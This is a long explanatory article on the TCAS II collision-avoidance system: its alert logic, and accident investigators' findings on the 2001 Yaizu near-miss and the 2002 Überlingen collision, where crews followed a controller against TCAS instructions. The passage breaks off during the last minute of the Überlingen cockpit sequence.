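# When pilots override collision avoidance systems: what accident investigations found and what designers changed

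## How airborne collision avoidance works and what it asks of the crew

An airborne collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft and warns the pilots when a collision may be seconds away. Airliners carry a product called TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System), which has to meet the standard that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, calls ACAS II. When TCAS II calculates that two aircraft are on course to pass dangerously close, it instructs the crew by synthetic voice and cockpit display to climb, descend or hold a particular vertical speed. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide carry TCAS II, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

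On most of those aircraft, the order has no effect until a pilot flies it. Some crews have instead followed a controller's opposite instruction or trusted their own view of the other aircraft. In 2002, one such decision contributed to a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, that killed 71 people. Investigators, regulators, courts and engineers have since had to decide how a crew should respond to the order and what the equipment should do when the crew does something else. Much of that depends on how TCAS II works out its orders and what its designers assumed about pilots.

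### The layers that keep aircraft apart

Route planning and air traffic control do most of the work of keeping aircraft apart, before TCAS is involved. They are the first two of ICAO's three layers of protection, and collision avoidance is the third. Planners design the routes and limit how much traffic enters a piece of airspace. For instance, eastbound flights cruise at odd levels and westbound flights at even ones (Katz, Moss et al., *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Controllers then assign headings and levels to keep aircraft a set minimum distance apart. Collision avoidance is needed when both planning and control have failed. On the ground, Short Term Conflict Alert compares radar tracks and warns the controller when two of them are converging. In the air, avoidance depends on TCAS and on pilots seeing the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL lists "providence", or chance, as the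 last thing that can prevent a collision.

Looking out of the window is the oldest of these defences, and it has often failed. Pilots may spot the other aircraft too late or misjudge where it is going, and the other crew may manoeuvre in a way that cancels out their avoiding action. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, when neither crew saw the other. Over San Diego in 1978, the crew of a Boeing 727 had a clearance that required them to keep visually clear of a Cessna, but they failed to do so. The Cessna had also left its cleared path, and 144 people died in the collision. In 1986 a light aircraft strayed into controlled airspace over Cerritos, California, and collided with a DC-9, killing 82. Congress then made TCAS II compulsory for many aircraft flying in US airspace. ICAO extended the requirement worldwide from 2003, after a Saudi Boeing 747 and a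 Kazakh Ilyushin 76 collided in 1996.

The designers made TCAS independent of radar, controllers and visual lookout so that it would not fail along with them. It sends its own radio signals and uses no data from ground radar, the controller's computer or the aircraft's navigation equipment, so a controller's mistake cannot enter its calculations.

TCAS may order crews to avoid each other even when the controller's plan would keep them safely apart. Suppose one aircraft is climbing fast and another descending fast towards adjacent levels 1,000 feet apart, as the controller intends. TCAS receives no input from the autopilots that are about to level them off, so it projects their present vertical speeds forward and may issue an order. EUROCONTROL reports that most orders come within the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. In more than two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft still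 had their full required separation when the order came. Crews call orders they think are unnecessary "nuisance alerts". Only later analysis of recorded data can establish whether an alert was unnecessary, and a crew with half a minute left cannot do that analysis.

### From a transponder reply to an order

Most aircraft in busy airspace carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to ground radar. TCAS transmits a similar interrogation from the air on 1030 megahertz, and nearby transponders reply on 1090. The delay before a reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the reply contains that aircraft's pressure altitude. TCAS interrogates a close aircraft about once a second and a distant one once every five seconds. It uses successive replies to compute how fast the distance and the altitude difference are changing, and it must do this reliably out to 14 nautical miles.

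TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet, both equipped with TCAS, flew toward each other at the same altitude over Brazil and collided. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working, which also put its TCAS on standby, and its crew had not noticed. The 737 crashed, killing all 154 people aboard.

Direction is harder to measure than distance, and a symbol on the TCAS traffic display may be as much as 30 degrees off the aircraft's true bearing. This is one reason TCAS II orders only vertical manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues give two more: airliners can manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, and a climb or descent leaves the aircraft on its route.

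From range and closing speed TCAS estimates the time left until the closest point of approach, the moment at which the two aircraft are nearest to each other. Engineers call this estimate tau:

tau (seconds) = range (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600

TCAS also computes a vertical tau by dividing the difference in altitude by the rate at which it is shrinking. In 1956, John Morrell, a scientist at the Bendix company, proposed alerting by time. This gives a crew the same warning of a military jet as of a light aircraft, whereas an alarm set at a fixed distance would give much less warning of the jet because it is faster.

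The US regulator, the FAA, lists the thresholds in its booklet on TCAS II. Above 20,000 feet, the first alert comes when tau falls below 48 seconds and the order when it falls below 35. Both also require the aircraft to be close in height, or about to be. For an order at typical cruising levels, that means an altitude difference of less than 700 feet or a vertical tau under 35 seconds. Longer thresholds would protect more airspace but produce more unnecessary alerts, so the times are shorter at lower altitudes. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, the threshold for an order is 15 seconds, and below about 1,000 feet TCAS gives no orders.

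Plain tau can warn too late when two aircraft converge slowly. At a closing speed of 60 knots, 35 seconds corresponds to 0.58 nautical miles, so two jets could get that close before the crew heard anything. The system therefore uses a modified tau, which ensures that the range condition is met by the time the aircraft are a fixed distance apart. For an order above 20,000 feet, that distance is 1.1 nautical miles. At long range and high closing speed, the two versions give almost the same result.

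The first alert is the traffic advisory (TA). A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns into an amber circle. The crew should look for the aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, but not do so on the TA alone, because the display is too coarse to steer by and most TAs are not followed by a further alert.

The resolution advisory (RA) is an order to the pilots. TCAS selects it in two steps, which Katz and colleagues describe in simplified form. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent for its own aircraft, up to the closest point of approach, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. The FAA adds that if one direction would take the aircraft through the other's altitude and the opposite direction gives enough room, TCAS picks the opposite direction. It then selects the mildest advisory in the chosen direction that still produces the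 required gap, which is 600 feet at most cruising levels. Sometimes "Level off, level off" is enough. "Climb, climb" and "Descend, descend" require at least 1,500 feet per minute. Red markings on the instruments show the pilots which vertical speeds to avoid, and many displays also show in green the speeds to fly.

If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units must not tell both crews to climb or both to descend. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly before the other, picks a direction from the geometry of the encounter, and transmits a restriction over the transponders' data link. If it chooses a climb, for example, it restricts the other unit to downward advisories. The second unit complies and picks only the strength of its own advisory. If both units choose the same direction at the same instant, the one on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Engineers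 call this process coordination, but EUROCONTROL considers the word misleading because the units do not negotiate and each only transmits its own choice.

TCAS reassesses the RA every second. If the projected gap is too small, TCAS can strengthen the RA in the same direction, typically from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, with the call "Increase climb" or "Increase descent". If the other aircraft's movement has made the original RA ineffective, TCAS can reverse it, calling "Descend, descend NOW" to a crew that was climbing. Between two equipped aircraft, it can generally reverse an RA only once per encounter, and designers later widened the conditions that allow a reversal. Once the gap is large enough, the RA weakens to "Level off", which limits how far the aircraft strays from its assigned altitude. When the other aircraft is no longer a threat, TCAS announces "Clear of conflict", and the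 crew returns to the controller's last clearance.

### The pilot in the equations

When TCAS projects a climb or descent for its own aircraft, it uses its designers' assumption that the pilot will start to respond within 5 seconds, change the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, and then hold 1,500 feet per minute. For a strengthened or reversed order, the designers assumed a response within 2.5 seconds and an acceleration of about a third of a g. TCAS selects the mildest order that works under these assumptions, so a pilot who responds more slowly or gently may end up with less separation than intended.

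The manoeuvre itself is small. According to European guidance reproduced by EUROCONTROL, a jet in level flight at 500 knots needs a pitch change of about 2 degrees to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and one at 250 knots needs about 4 degrees. It is demanding because the pilot normally has to disconnect the autopilot and leave the assigned altitude before finding the other aircraft, asking the controller or working out what went wrong. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a page of lessons from the Überlingen collision, explains that the designers expected crews to manoeuvre without clearance from the controller and to report it once their workload allowed.

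One of the two crews at Überlingen responded as the designers intended. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), the Boeing 757's autopilot went off about 2 seconds after the order to descend, and the aircraft reached 1,500 feet per minute 12 seconds later. The designers assumed a pilot who starts at 5 seconds but reaches the full rate at about 8, because he pushes harder. The Boeing's recorded acceleration changed by only about a tenth of a g, but its earlier start largely made up for the gentler response. If its descent rate had built up evenly and then stayed at 1,500 feet per minute, it would have lost about 675 feet over 35 seconds, compared with roughly 710 for the designers' assumed pilot.

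### Two jets at 900 knots

Two jets flying towards each other at the same cruising level, with a combined closing speed of 900 knots, get a quarter of a nautical mile closer every second. The traffic advisory (TA) comes 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 nautical miles apart. The resolution advisory (RA) comes at 35 seconds, when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart, and one crew gets "Climb" while the other gets "Descend".

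The designers assume that the aircraft's vertical speed does not change for the first 5 seconds of the pilot's response. The aircraft then accelerates at 0.25 g, or about 8 feet per second each second, so it takes roughly 3 seconds and 39 feet to reach the required rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. It covers another 672 feet at that rate in the remaining time of nearly 27 seconds, for a total of about 710 feet. Two aircraft that respond this way in opposite directions end up about 1,420 feet apart.

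The same calculation gives the vertical gap when crews respond differently. In every row, the two aircraft start at the same altitude, and TCAS has told the first crew to descend and the second to climb.

| First crew | Second crew | Vertical gap after 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Descends as assumed | Climbs as assumed | about 1,420 feet |
| Descends as assumed | Stays level | about 710 feet |
| Descends, starting 10 seconds late | Stays level | about 460 feet |
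| Descends as assumed | Descends at the same time and rate | none |

If a crew ignores its resolution advisory (RA) and flies straight on, the other aircraft's manoeuvre alone can still produce more than the 600 feet of vertical separation that the logic aims for at this height. Each second of delay in following an RA reduces the separation by 25 feet. Manoeuvring opposite to the RA is much worse than ignoring it or responding late, because every foot moved in the wrong direction removes a foot of the separation that the other crew gains by following its own RA.

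Strengthening the advisory recovers only part of the lost separation. Suppose both aircraft are descending at 1,500 feet per minute and, with 15 seconds left, the crew following TCAS gets an advisory to increase to 2,500. If they respond exactly as the designers assumed, they gain about 195 feet on the other aircraft before the closest point of approach. That could be enough to avoid a collision, but it is a third of the intended separation, and the gain disappears if the other crew also steepens its descent.

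### Who holds the controls and who knows about the order

TCAS II calculates and announces a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction for avoiding another aircraft, and on most aircraft the pilots carry it out themselves. The autopilot can do this on some newer Airbus aircraft, but elsewhere pilots may doubt the RA if it conflicts with what they see or hear. Current international rules require pilots to follow an RA even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

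The controller usually cannot see the RA. Some countries send it automatically to the controller's screen, but ICAO has published no procedures for using such a display. Elsewhere, the controller learns of the RA when a pilot says "TCAS RA" on the radio. Until then, a controller who notices the two aircraft converging will tell one of them to climb or descend, and that instruction may contradict the RA. According to EUROCONTROL, the pilot may then assume that the controller is fully aware of the situation and has the better solution, when the controller does not know about the RA. Once a pilot reports the RA, the controller must stop trying to change the flight path of the aircraft involved and is no longer responsible for separating them.

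In EUROCONTROL's monitoring data, both aircraft received an RA in 16% of encounters and only one did in 80%; in the remaining 4% the other aircraft had no TCAS. When both crews have an RA, each RA is sound only if the other crew follows its own, or at least does not do the opposite. When one aircraft's TCAS selects a climb, it restricts the other aircraft to descending. If the first crew then descends, the second crew flies towards them by correctly following its RA, and its TCAS cannot issue an upward advisory unless the logic reverses the direction. If the first aircraft had carried no TCAS, the second aircraft's TCAS could have selected either direction. EUROCONTROL concludes that a crew which disregards a coordinated RA may leave the other aircraft less well protected than if its own aircraft had carried no TCAS.

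## Two Japan Airlines jets near Yaizu, January 2001

On 31 January 2001, seventeen months before the collision over Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets received coordinated resolution advisories (RAs), but only one crew followed its RA. The jets, carrying 677 people between them, descended together off the coastal city of Yaizu, southwest of Tokyo, until both crews swerved at the last moment. Nobody died, but 100 people on one jet were injured.

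Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission published its report on 12 July 2002. Its investigators had flight recorder and radar data, TCAS data logged on both aircraft, and testimony from the pilots and controllers. They had no recording of what the pilots said to each other, because the cockpit voice recorders kept only the latest 30 minutes and both aircraft flew on for longer than that.

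### The wrong flight number

Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, had left Tokyo for Okinawa and was climbing to FL390. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 aboard, was flying level at FL370 from Pusan, South Korea, to Tokyo's Narita airport. A trainee controller was handling both flights, with a supervisor beside him.

The trainee answered when the DC-10 called in at 15:48, but at the time he was trying to reach an American Airlines flight that was still at FL390, the level to which he had just cleared the 747. The supervisor was probably arranging the American flight's transfer with the neighbouring sector. By about 15:52, when the radio grew quieter and she began going over his work with him, both had forgotten the DC-10.

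The controllers' radar display normally flashes a conflict alert three minutes before two aircraft would lose their required spacing. This time it gave much less warning, because the 747 flew west until 15:53:50, when it began a planned left turn across the DC-10's path. The alert appeared at 15:54:15, 56 seconds before the aircraft passed each other.

The trainee decided to send the DC-10 down. The Commission agreed with that choice, since an aircraft in level flight is easier to descend than one that is climbing. But he addressed the instruction to flight 907, the 747. He was startled, and the lines joining the two aircraft to their labels had crossed on his display. The 747 crew read the instruction back with their own flight number, but neither he nor the supervisor noticed the mistake. Both controllers were later tried over the incident.

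### From the instruction to the swerve

The traffic advisory had sounded in both cockpits by 15:54:19, when the aircraft were about 12.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 910 knots. The trainee gave his instruction between 15:54:27 and 15:54:32. The 747's captain immediately disconnected the autopilot and began to pull back the thrust levers.

At 15:54:34 the DC-10's TCAS issued a command to descend, and a second later the 747's TCAS issued a command to climb. The 747 crew were still reading back the controller's instruction, and the control centre's tape recorded "Climb, climb, climb" behind the pilot's voice. Neither controller recognised the sound. The 747 captain told his crew he would continue the descent.

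The 747's momentum carried it up to about FL372 before it began to descend at around 15:54:40. The DC-10's first officer had disconnected the autothrottle at the traffic advisory, expecting an order to follow. He disconnected the autopilot five seconds after the RA and lowered the nose. The two aircraft began descending within about a second of each other.

The trainee still believed that he had told the DC-10 to descend. When he saw it stay level, he told its crew at 15:54:38 to turn right. The DC-10 crew were busy with the RA and did not hear him. Part of their call sign had also been cut off, because the 747's transmitter stayed on for a second or two after its crew stopped speaking. A turn would not have conflicted with a vertical order. The Commission calculated that a prompt turn would have taken the DC-10 across the 747's path 0.67 nautical miles ahead of the 747 if flown on autopilot,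 or about 1 mile ahead if flown by hand.

At 15:54:49, at the same time as a second instruction to turn, the DC-10's TCAS strengthened its RA to "Increase descent" because it had calculated that the existing rate would produce less than 200 feet of vertical separation. The captain extended the speed brakes to descend faster. The supervisor then took over the radio and told flight 957 to descend, but there was no such flight in her airspace. At 15:55:02 she told the 747 to climb, but its crew did not answer.

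The recorded altitudes, which contain some error and come in steps of 100 feet, show how closely the descents matched.

| Time | Boeing 747 (RA: climb) | DC-10 (RA: descend) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:54:35 | about 37,100 feet, still climbing | 37,000 feet, level |
| 15:54:49 | 37,000 feet | 36,900 feet |
| 15:54:56 | 36,700 feet | 36,700 feet |
| 15:55:02 | 36,500 feet | 36,400 feet |
| 15:55:06 | 36,200 feet | 36,100 feet |
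| 15:55:09 | 35,800 feet | 35,800 feet |
| 15:55:11 | 35,500 feet | 35,700 feet |

The 747's TCAS strengthened its order from a climb to "Increase climb" only at 15:55:06, five seconds before the aircraft passed. Until then it had calculated that an ordinary climb would give more than 200 feet of separation. According to the ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), neither unit could reverse its order because both ran software version 6.04a, which could not do so in an encounter like this one.

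At about 15:55:05 the 747's captain realised the DC-10 was staying in the same place in his windscreen, which meant the two aircraft were going to collide. He pushed the nose down hard. The DC-10's pilots saw the top of the 747's fuselage and understood it was diving. Both pulled back on the controls without time to speak, and the 747 passed underneath.

The cabin crew of the 747 had just begun serving drinks when the push briefly produced a vertical acceleration of minus 0.55 g. It threw unbelted passengers, attendants and trolleys weighing around 50 kilograms into the air, and then they fell back. One trolley broke through a ceiling panel and stayed there. Seven passengers and two attendants were seriously injured, and 91 people had minor injuries. The DC-10's pull-up reached 1.84 g, but that pressed people into their seats, and nobody aboard was hurt.

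Published figures for the miss distance vary widely. Early press reports gave 10 metres, which was the 747 captain's estimate of the vertical gap. The Commission and Japan's Electronic Navigation Research Institute fitted smooth paths to the radar data and checked them against the ranges that TCAS had recorded. They estimated that the closest straight-line distance between the two aircraft's TCAS antennas was 135 metres, give or take 30, with an altitude difference of 130 feet, give or take 70. These margins are one standard deviation, so the true value has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying within them. The 130 feet in the ACAS II Bulletin is this altitude difference.

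### Why the captain kept descending

The captain was 40 and had flown nearly 3,800 hours on the 747-400. His reasons for continuing to descend seemed sensible, and investigators tested them against the recorded data and in a flight simulator.

He had already begun the maneuver to descend when TCAS issued the command to climb. He remembered the controller's instruction as coming before both the TA and the RA, but the recordings show that it came after the TA and before the RA. When the RA sounded, he had moved the thrust levers only two or three seconds earlier, and the 747 was still climbing. It reached its highest point five seconds later.

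The captain doubted that the engines would recover in time. He had consulted a manual for an older 747 model, which listed 20 to 30 seconds, and occasionally a minute, for an engine to go from idle to cruise thrust at high altitude. In the simulator, engines that had settled at idle took 18 seconds to reach full climb thrust at 30,000 feet and 24 seconds at 40,000 feet. But the 747's engines had not had time to settle. When the investigators held the thrust levers at idle for only five seconds, thrust returned in about ten seconds.

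The investigators also flew the whole manoeuvre in a simulator, pulling the thrust levers to idle for five seconds and then following the climb order. The simulated aircraft held FL372 for about nine seconds, then climbed steadily to about 37,800 feet by the time of closest approach. The Commission concluded that the 747 could have climbed, and that the difficulty was psychological because the captain had made his decision, was already acting on it and had very little time to change his mind. Thrust and pitch rose briefly just after the RA, but the investigators could not determine whether the captain had started to respond to it or the autothrottle had moved the levers.

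He also trusted the controller. He thought a controller who handles many aircraft knows the whole traffic situation, and that the instruction might take account of aircraft he himself did not know about. The first officer, sitting behind him, did not think the instruction "smart" but found it plausible. But the trainee controller had been unaware of the DC-10 until the alert appeared, about twelve seconds before he gave the instruction, and he could not see either RA.

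Even an instruction to the right aircraft could have contradicted TCAS. The controllers' display updated each aircraft's position about every ten seconds and took another two or three to process it, so the positions they saw were between 2 and 13 seconds old. Two aircraft closing at 910 knots get 3.3 nautical miles closer in 13 seconds. The Commission also counted six radio transmissions between the controllers and the two crews from the conflict alert to the moment of passing, and each one contained an error, left one uncorrected, or went unheard. It concluded that by the time TCAS issues an RA, a controller can no longer be relied on to keep the aircraft safely apart.

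### Judging another jet by eye

The captain could see the DC-10. His crew had spotted its contrail about 40 nautical miles away in clear weather, and he apparently believed he could steer around it by eye if necessary. To test this, the investigators calculated how large the DC-10 would have looked from the 747.

| Distance | Apparent size of the DC-10 | Approximate time left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nautical miles | 0.3 degrees | 23 seconds |
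| 1.5 nautical miles | 1 degree | 7 seconds |
| 0.8 nautical miles | 2 degrees | 4 seconds |

The aircraft were more than 8 nautical miles apart when the resolution advisories (RAs) came, so the captain had to choose a direction while the DC-10 was little more than a dot with a contrail. He could not have seen whether its nose was up or down until a few seconds before the two aircraft passed.

At that height there was also nothing behind the DC-10 against which to judge its altitude. Pilots recognise a collision course when the other aircraft stays in one place in the windscreen, but the DC-10's apparent position kept changing while the 747 was turning. The DC-10 was also approaching from the right with the sun behind it, while the 747's captain sat on the left. After the turn, the 747 remained banked about 5 degrees to the left, which made the vertical gap even harder to judge.

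The captain thought the DC-10 was flying level at FL370, but it had begun to descend at almost the same time as his 747. When he pushed the nose down to pass beneath it, the DC-10 was slightly below him, according to the recorded altitudes, so the 747 dived through the DC-10's altitude about two seconds before the aircraft passed each other. The Commission concluded that at high speed and altitude it is practically impossible for pilots to judge another aircraft's movements precisely until the two are very close.

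The DC-10 crew also went against their RA, climbing about six seconds before the two aircraft passed, when they were close enough to see the 747's attitude. The Commission considered this pull-up appropriate because the 747 was by then visibly diving. Seeing the other aircraft helped the pilots make an emergency maneuver at the end, but neither crew could have judged by eye which way to go half a minute earlier.

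From 15:54:54, 17 seconds before the aircraft passed, the 747's traffic display showed a small downward arrow beside the DC-10's symbol, indicating that it was descending. The Commission thought that none of the four pilots in the 747's cockpit had noticed the arrow, because all of them were looking outside. Late in the investigation, the first officer said he had warned the captain that the DC-10 was descending, but the captain said he had not been aware of any warning. The Commission thought the first officer had probably said this, but noted that he had judged the descent by eye and had not told the captain to climb.

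The seating was part of the problem. The pilot in the right-hand seat should have been comparing the display with the view outside and advising the captain. A trainee with 30 hours on the 747-400 was in that seat, while the qualified first officer sat behind the captain, where he could not easily see the display. The Commission thought the trainee might also have been reluctant to correct his instructor.

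### The fear of a stall

The captain also worried that a climb might stall the aircraft. In thin air, an airliner's cruising speed is closer to its stall speed, below which its wings can't produce enough lift. The 747 was flying at an indicated airspeed of about 280 knots and would have stalled at about 215, a margin that EUROCONTROL (2006) gives as about 65 knots.

That margin could itself be turned into height. If the engines only offset drag, an aircraft can still climb by slowing down:

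height gained = (initial speed² − final speed²) ÷ (2 × gravitational acceleration)

Slowing from 280 to 260 knots indicated airspeed would have reduced the 747's true airspeed from 253 to 236 metres per second. From these speeds, the Commission calculated an altitude gain of 424 metres, or about 1,390 feet. At 260 knots the aircraft would still have been 20 per cent above its stalling speed.

The simulator trials showed that the captain's fear could have been justified if he had pulled up hard, but following a TCAS climb order takes only a gentle pull. With thrust restored and the nose rising at 1 degree per second, the aircraft gained 1,400 feet in about 17 seconds before it began to buffet, the shaking that warns of a stall. At 2 degrees per second, the buffet began after only five or six seconds and the aircraft gained no useful height. In another trial, at 45,000 feet, the simulated aircraft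 still climbed 1,300 feet in a minute and lost about 22 knots. Manufacturers may have to block climb orders at high altitude on types that cannot climb safely there, but Boeing had assessed the 747-400 and found no need to do so.

The captain could not have known most of this. His recurrent simulator training on TCAS took place at 5,000 or 11,000 feet, and the manuals did not explain how the aircraft would perform in a climb ordered near 37,000 feet. Even so, the Commission argued that he should have climbed as far as he safely could, because even a weak climb would not have cancelled the effect of the DC-10's descent.

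### What obedience would have achieved

According to EUROCONTROL, the aircraft would have passed about 1,600 feet apart if the 747 had followed its RA from the start. The simulator result supports a figure of that size, since a 747 at 37,800 feet would have been about 1,535 feet above a DC-10 that responded as TCAS's designers assumed and lost some 735 feet in 36 seconds. The simulator was for a slightly different version of the 747, and the investigators did not intend the trials as exact measurements, but either figure is well over twice the 600 feet that TCAS normally aims for at cruising levels.

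A late switch from descent to climb might also have worked. In one trial, the crew reversed after 20 seconds of descent, roughly when they could have noticed the arrow on the display. The aircraft was at about 36,200 feet at closest approach, and the Commission estimated that it would have passed above the DC-10.

The investigators also considered what would have happened if the controller had not told the 747 to descend. The 747 would have reached about 38,100 feet, some 1,000 feet above the DC-10 if that jet had stayed level. That is half the required separation at that height, but the jets would not have nearly collided. The mistaken instruction made the situation much more dangerous, and the climb order gave the 747's captain a chance to undo it.

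### What the rules and manuals told the captain

The Commission added to the captain's own reasons that he did not sufficiently understand how important it was to follow an RA or how dangerous it was to manoeuvre against one. It attributed this largely to the rules, manuals and training of the time.

ICAO's operating procedures for pilots did not say that they should comply with an RA, or what to do if a controller contradicted it. They stated that nothing in the procedures should prevent captains from using their "best judgment and full authority" to resolve a conflict. ICAO warned against manoeuvring opposite to an RA only in guidance attached to its technical standard for the equipment, which pilots had little reason to read. In a circular, Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau assured pilots that they would not break the law by leaving their clearance to follow an RA, but it did not tell them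 which order had priority.

Japan Airlines told its pilots to comply with an RA immediately unless the captain considered it unsafe, but did not explain what "unsafe" meant. A captain who feared a stall could reasonably have thought the exception covered him. The 747's flight manual also warned that a crew who disregarded an RA might cancel out the other crew's response, but that warning was missing from the operating manuals that pilots used every day. The DC-10's manual explained prominently that two TCAS units give opposite orders. The equivalent passage in the 747's manual was easy to overlook and did not mention this.

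British authorities had already advised pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instructions, and never to manoeuvre opposite to an RA. The European and American authorities had published similar advice. The Commission pointed out that Japanese pilots were not required to know other countries' rules and did not usually consult them.

In 1998 the captain attended a class where Japan Airlines showed a video that covered the risk of following a controller's instruction against an RA. The Commission thought a single class was not enough to make him remember the point. He had practised following RAs in the simulator, but never with a controller telling him to do the opposite.

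In its analysis, the Commission said these gaps influenced the captain's decision. EUROCONTROL called the decision itself a major cause of the incident. The two judgements are compatible, since the captain made the wrong choice under rules that did not clearly forbid it.

The reporting rules also left the crews and controllers with less information than they could have had. Both ICAO's wording and the Japanese circular could be read as allowing a crew to report an RA after the danger had passed, and Japan Airlines' own manuals told crews to do so. The DC-10 crew reported theirs ten seconds after the aircraft had passed each other. If they had reported it as they began to descend, the 747 crew, who were on the same frequency, might have realised that the DC-10 was descending too, and the controllers might have stopped issuing instructions. No rule required the 747 crew to report an RA that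 they were not following.

On 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen, the Commission asked ICAO to make two changes to its operating procedures. The first was to state explicitly that pilots should comply with an RA and that manoeuvring against one is dangerous. The second was to specify when pilots should tell controllers that they are departing from an instruction or clearance.

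## The collision over Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, two jets collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The other was a DHL Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. All 71 people died. As at Yaizu, a controller told one crew to descend just before TCAS issued a climb instruction, and they kept descending, though this time the controller was speaking to the crew he meant to address.

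The German investigators of the BFU took almost two years over their report. Its times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

### A control room under repair

The Swiss company Skyguide controlled this part of German airspace from Zurich. Two controllers had come on duty for the night, but at about 21:15 one went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance and would normally have returned early in the morning. Managers had known about this practice for years and tolerated it. The controller who stayed had to plan the traffic, talk to the aircraft and cover some of the supervisor's duties. His one assistant was not qualified to control aircraft.

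That night technicians were also changing how the centre's computers divided up the airspace. During the work the radar ran in a fallback mode that still showed aircraft but no longer matched them automatically to their flight plans, and the visual conflict alert did not work. The controller knew that he now had to keep aircraft 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5, but he did not know that he had lost the alert, and nothing on his screen showed this. Neither controller had read the written instructions for the work, which in any case did not explain how it would affect their equipment. At 21:23 the technicians also switched off the main telephone lines. The controller had refused their first request to do this but agreed to the second after being assured that a backup system was available, which turned out to be faulty.

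Skyguide had rules for a controller working alone at a quiet sector by day, which the BFU's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* (2004), reproduce. The rules required radar and communications to be working properly, the visual alert to be on, and a supervisor to check the traffic frequently. The night shift met none of these conditions, and no written procedure covered it.

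At 21:26:36 the controller cleared the Boeing to climb to FL360, which it reached at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew called him. Their aircraft was flying at the same level, on a course that crossed the Boeing's at a right angle. The two aircraft were still 64 nautical miles apart, and a routine instruction would have separated them, but the controller did not notice the conflict. The paper strips that listed each flight's route showed no common crossing point, so he would have had to compare them with the radar to find it.

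The controller was occupied with a third aircraft, a delayed Airbus A320 approaching Friedrichshafen. To talk to its crew, he had to roll his chair to the next workstation, which had a different frequency and a map at a different scale. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen about the arrival, using the faulty backup line. The BFU calculated that 21:33:49 was the latest he could order the Tupolev to descend at a normal rate and still preserve the required separation. A working visual alert would have warned him roughly 45 seconds before that.

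Controllers at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe received an alert at 21:33:24. From 21:33:36 they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, even using the priority button, and heard first a busy signal and then a ringing tone. The FAA mentions only three calls in its summary of the accident, which are the calls from Karlsruhe that the Zurich equipment logged from 21:34:44, after the main lines had come back. Nobody had told the Zurich controller that the lines were working again, and the BFU thought this was very probably why he let the telephone ring.

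Karlsruhe first tried to reach the Zurich controller only 13 seconds before the BFU's deadline. If he had answered, he could still have ordered the Tupolev to descend about a minute earlier, and the aircraft would have been well on its way down before TCAS intervened. The Karlsruhe controllers could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with him first. The BFU thought they were right not to try, because a broadcast would have caused confusion. It also could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

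### The last minute in both cockpits

The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing first. From about 21:33 they discussed a symbol on their TCAS display that was approaching from the left. At 21:34:36 the commander, who was flying from the left-hand seat, said he had the aircraft in sight, then read its relative altitude off the display as zero. In the Boeing, the first officer had just handed the controls to the captain and gone to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. He would probably have stayed in his seat if either pilot had noticed the Tupolev.

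The TA sounded in both cockpits at 21:34:42, with the aircraft 10 nautical miles apart. At 21:34:49 the controller radioed the Tupolev, "descend flight level 350, expedite, I have crossing traffic". His transmission lasted nearly eight seconds. Before it ended, the instructor in the right-hand seat, who was in charge of the flight, told the commander to descend. At 21:34:56, as the controller finished speaking and the commander pushed the control column forward, TCAS issued a climb RA to the Tupolev and a descend RA to the Boeing.

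TCAS chose those directions because of a height difference of about 50 feet. Both aircraft were cruising at FL360, but their transponders reported the Boeing as slightly lower, so sending it down kept the two from crossing altitudes. If the Tupolev had been lower, TCAS would probably have instructed its crew to descend, as the controller did.

Three seconds after the RA, the Tupolev's copilot, seated behind the commander, said, "It says 'climb'." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" At 21:35:02 the commander pulled the column back, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. The BFU concluded that he was steadying a descent he had begun abruptly, after considering whether he was responding late to the RA, or to the copilot.

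The crew had not acknowledged the controller's order, evidently because they were disagreeing about it, so he repeated it more emphatically at 21:35:03. This ended the discussion, and someone, probably the instructor, pulled the thrust levers further back. The commander lowered the nose again, and the instructor read back the instruction.

The controller then told them they had traffic "at your 2 o'clock position now at 3-6-0", meaning ahead and to the right at FL360. The Boeing was ahead and to the left, at 10 o'clock, and had already descended from FL360. The controller could not yet see the descent because his display updated only every 12 seconds. The instructor searched ahead and to the right but found nothing. Nine seconds before the collision, he asked where the other aircraft was, and the copilot told him it was on the left.

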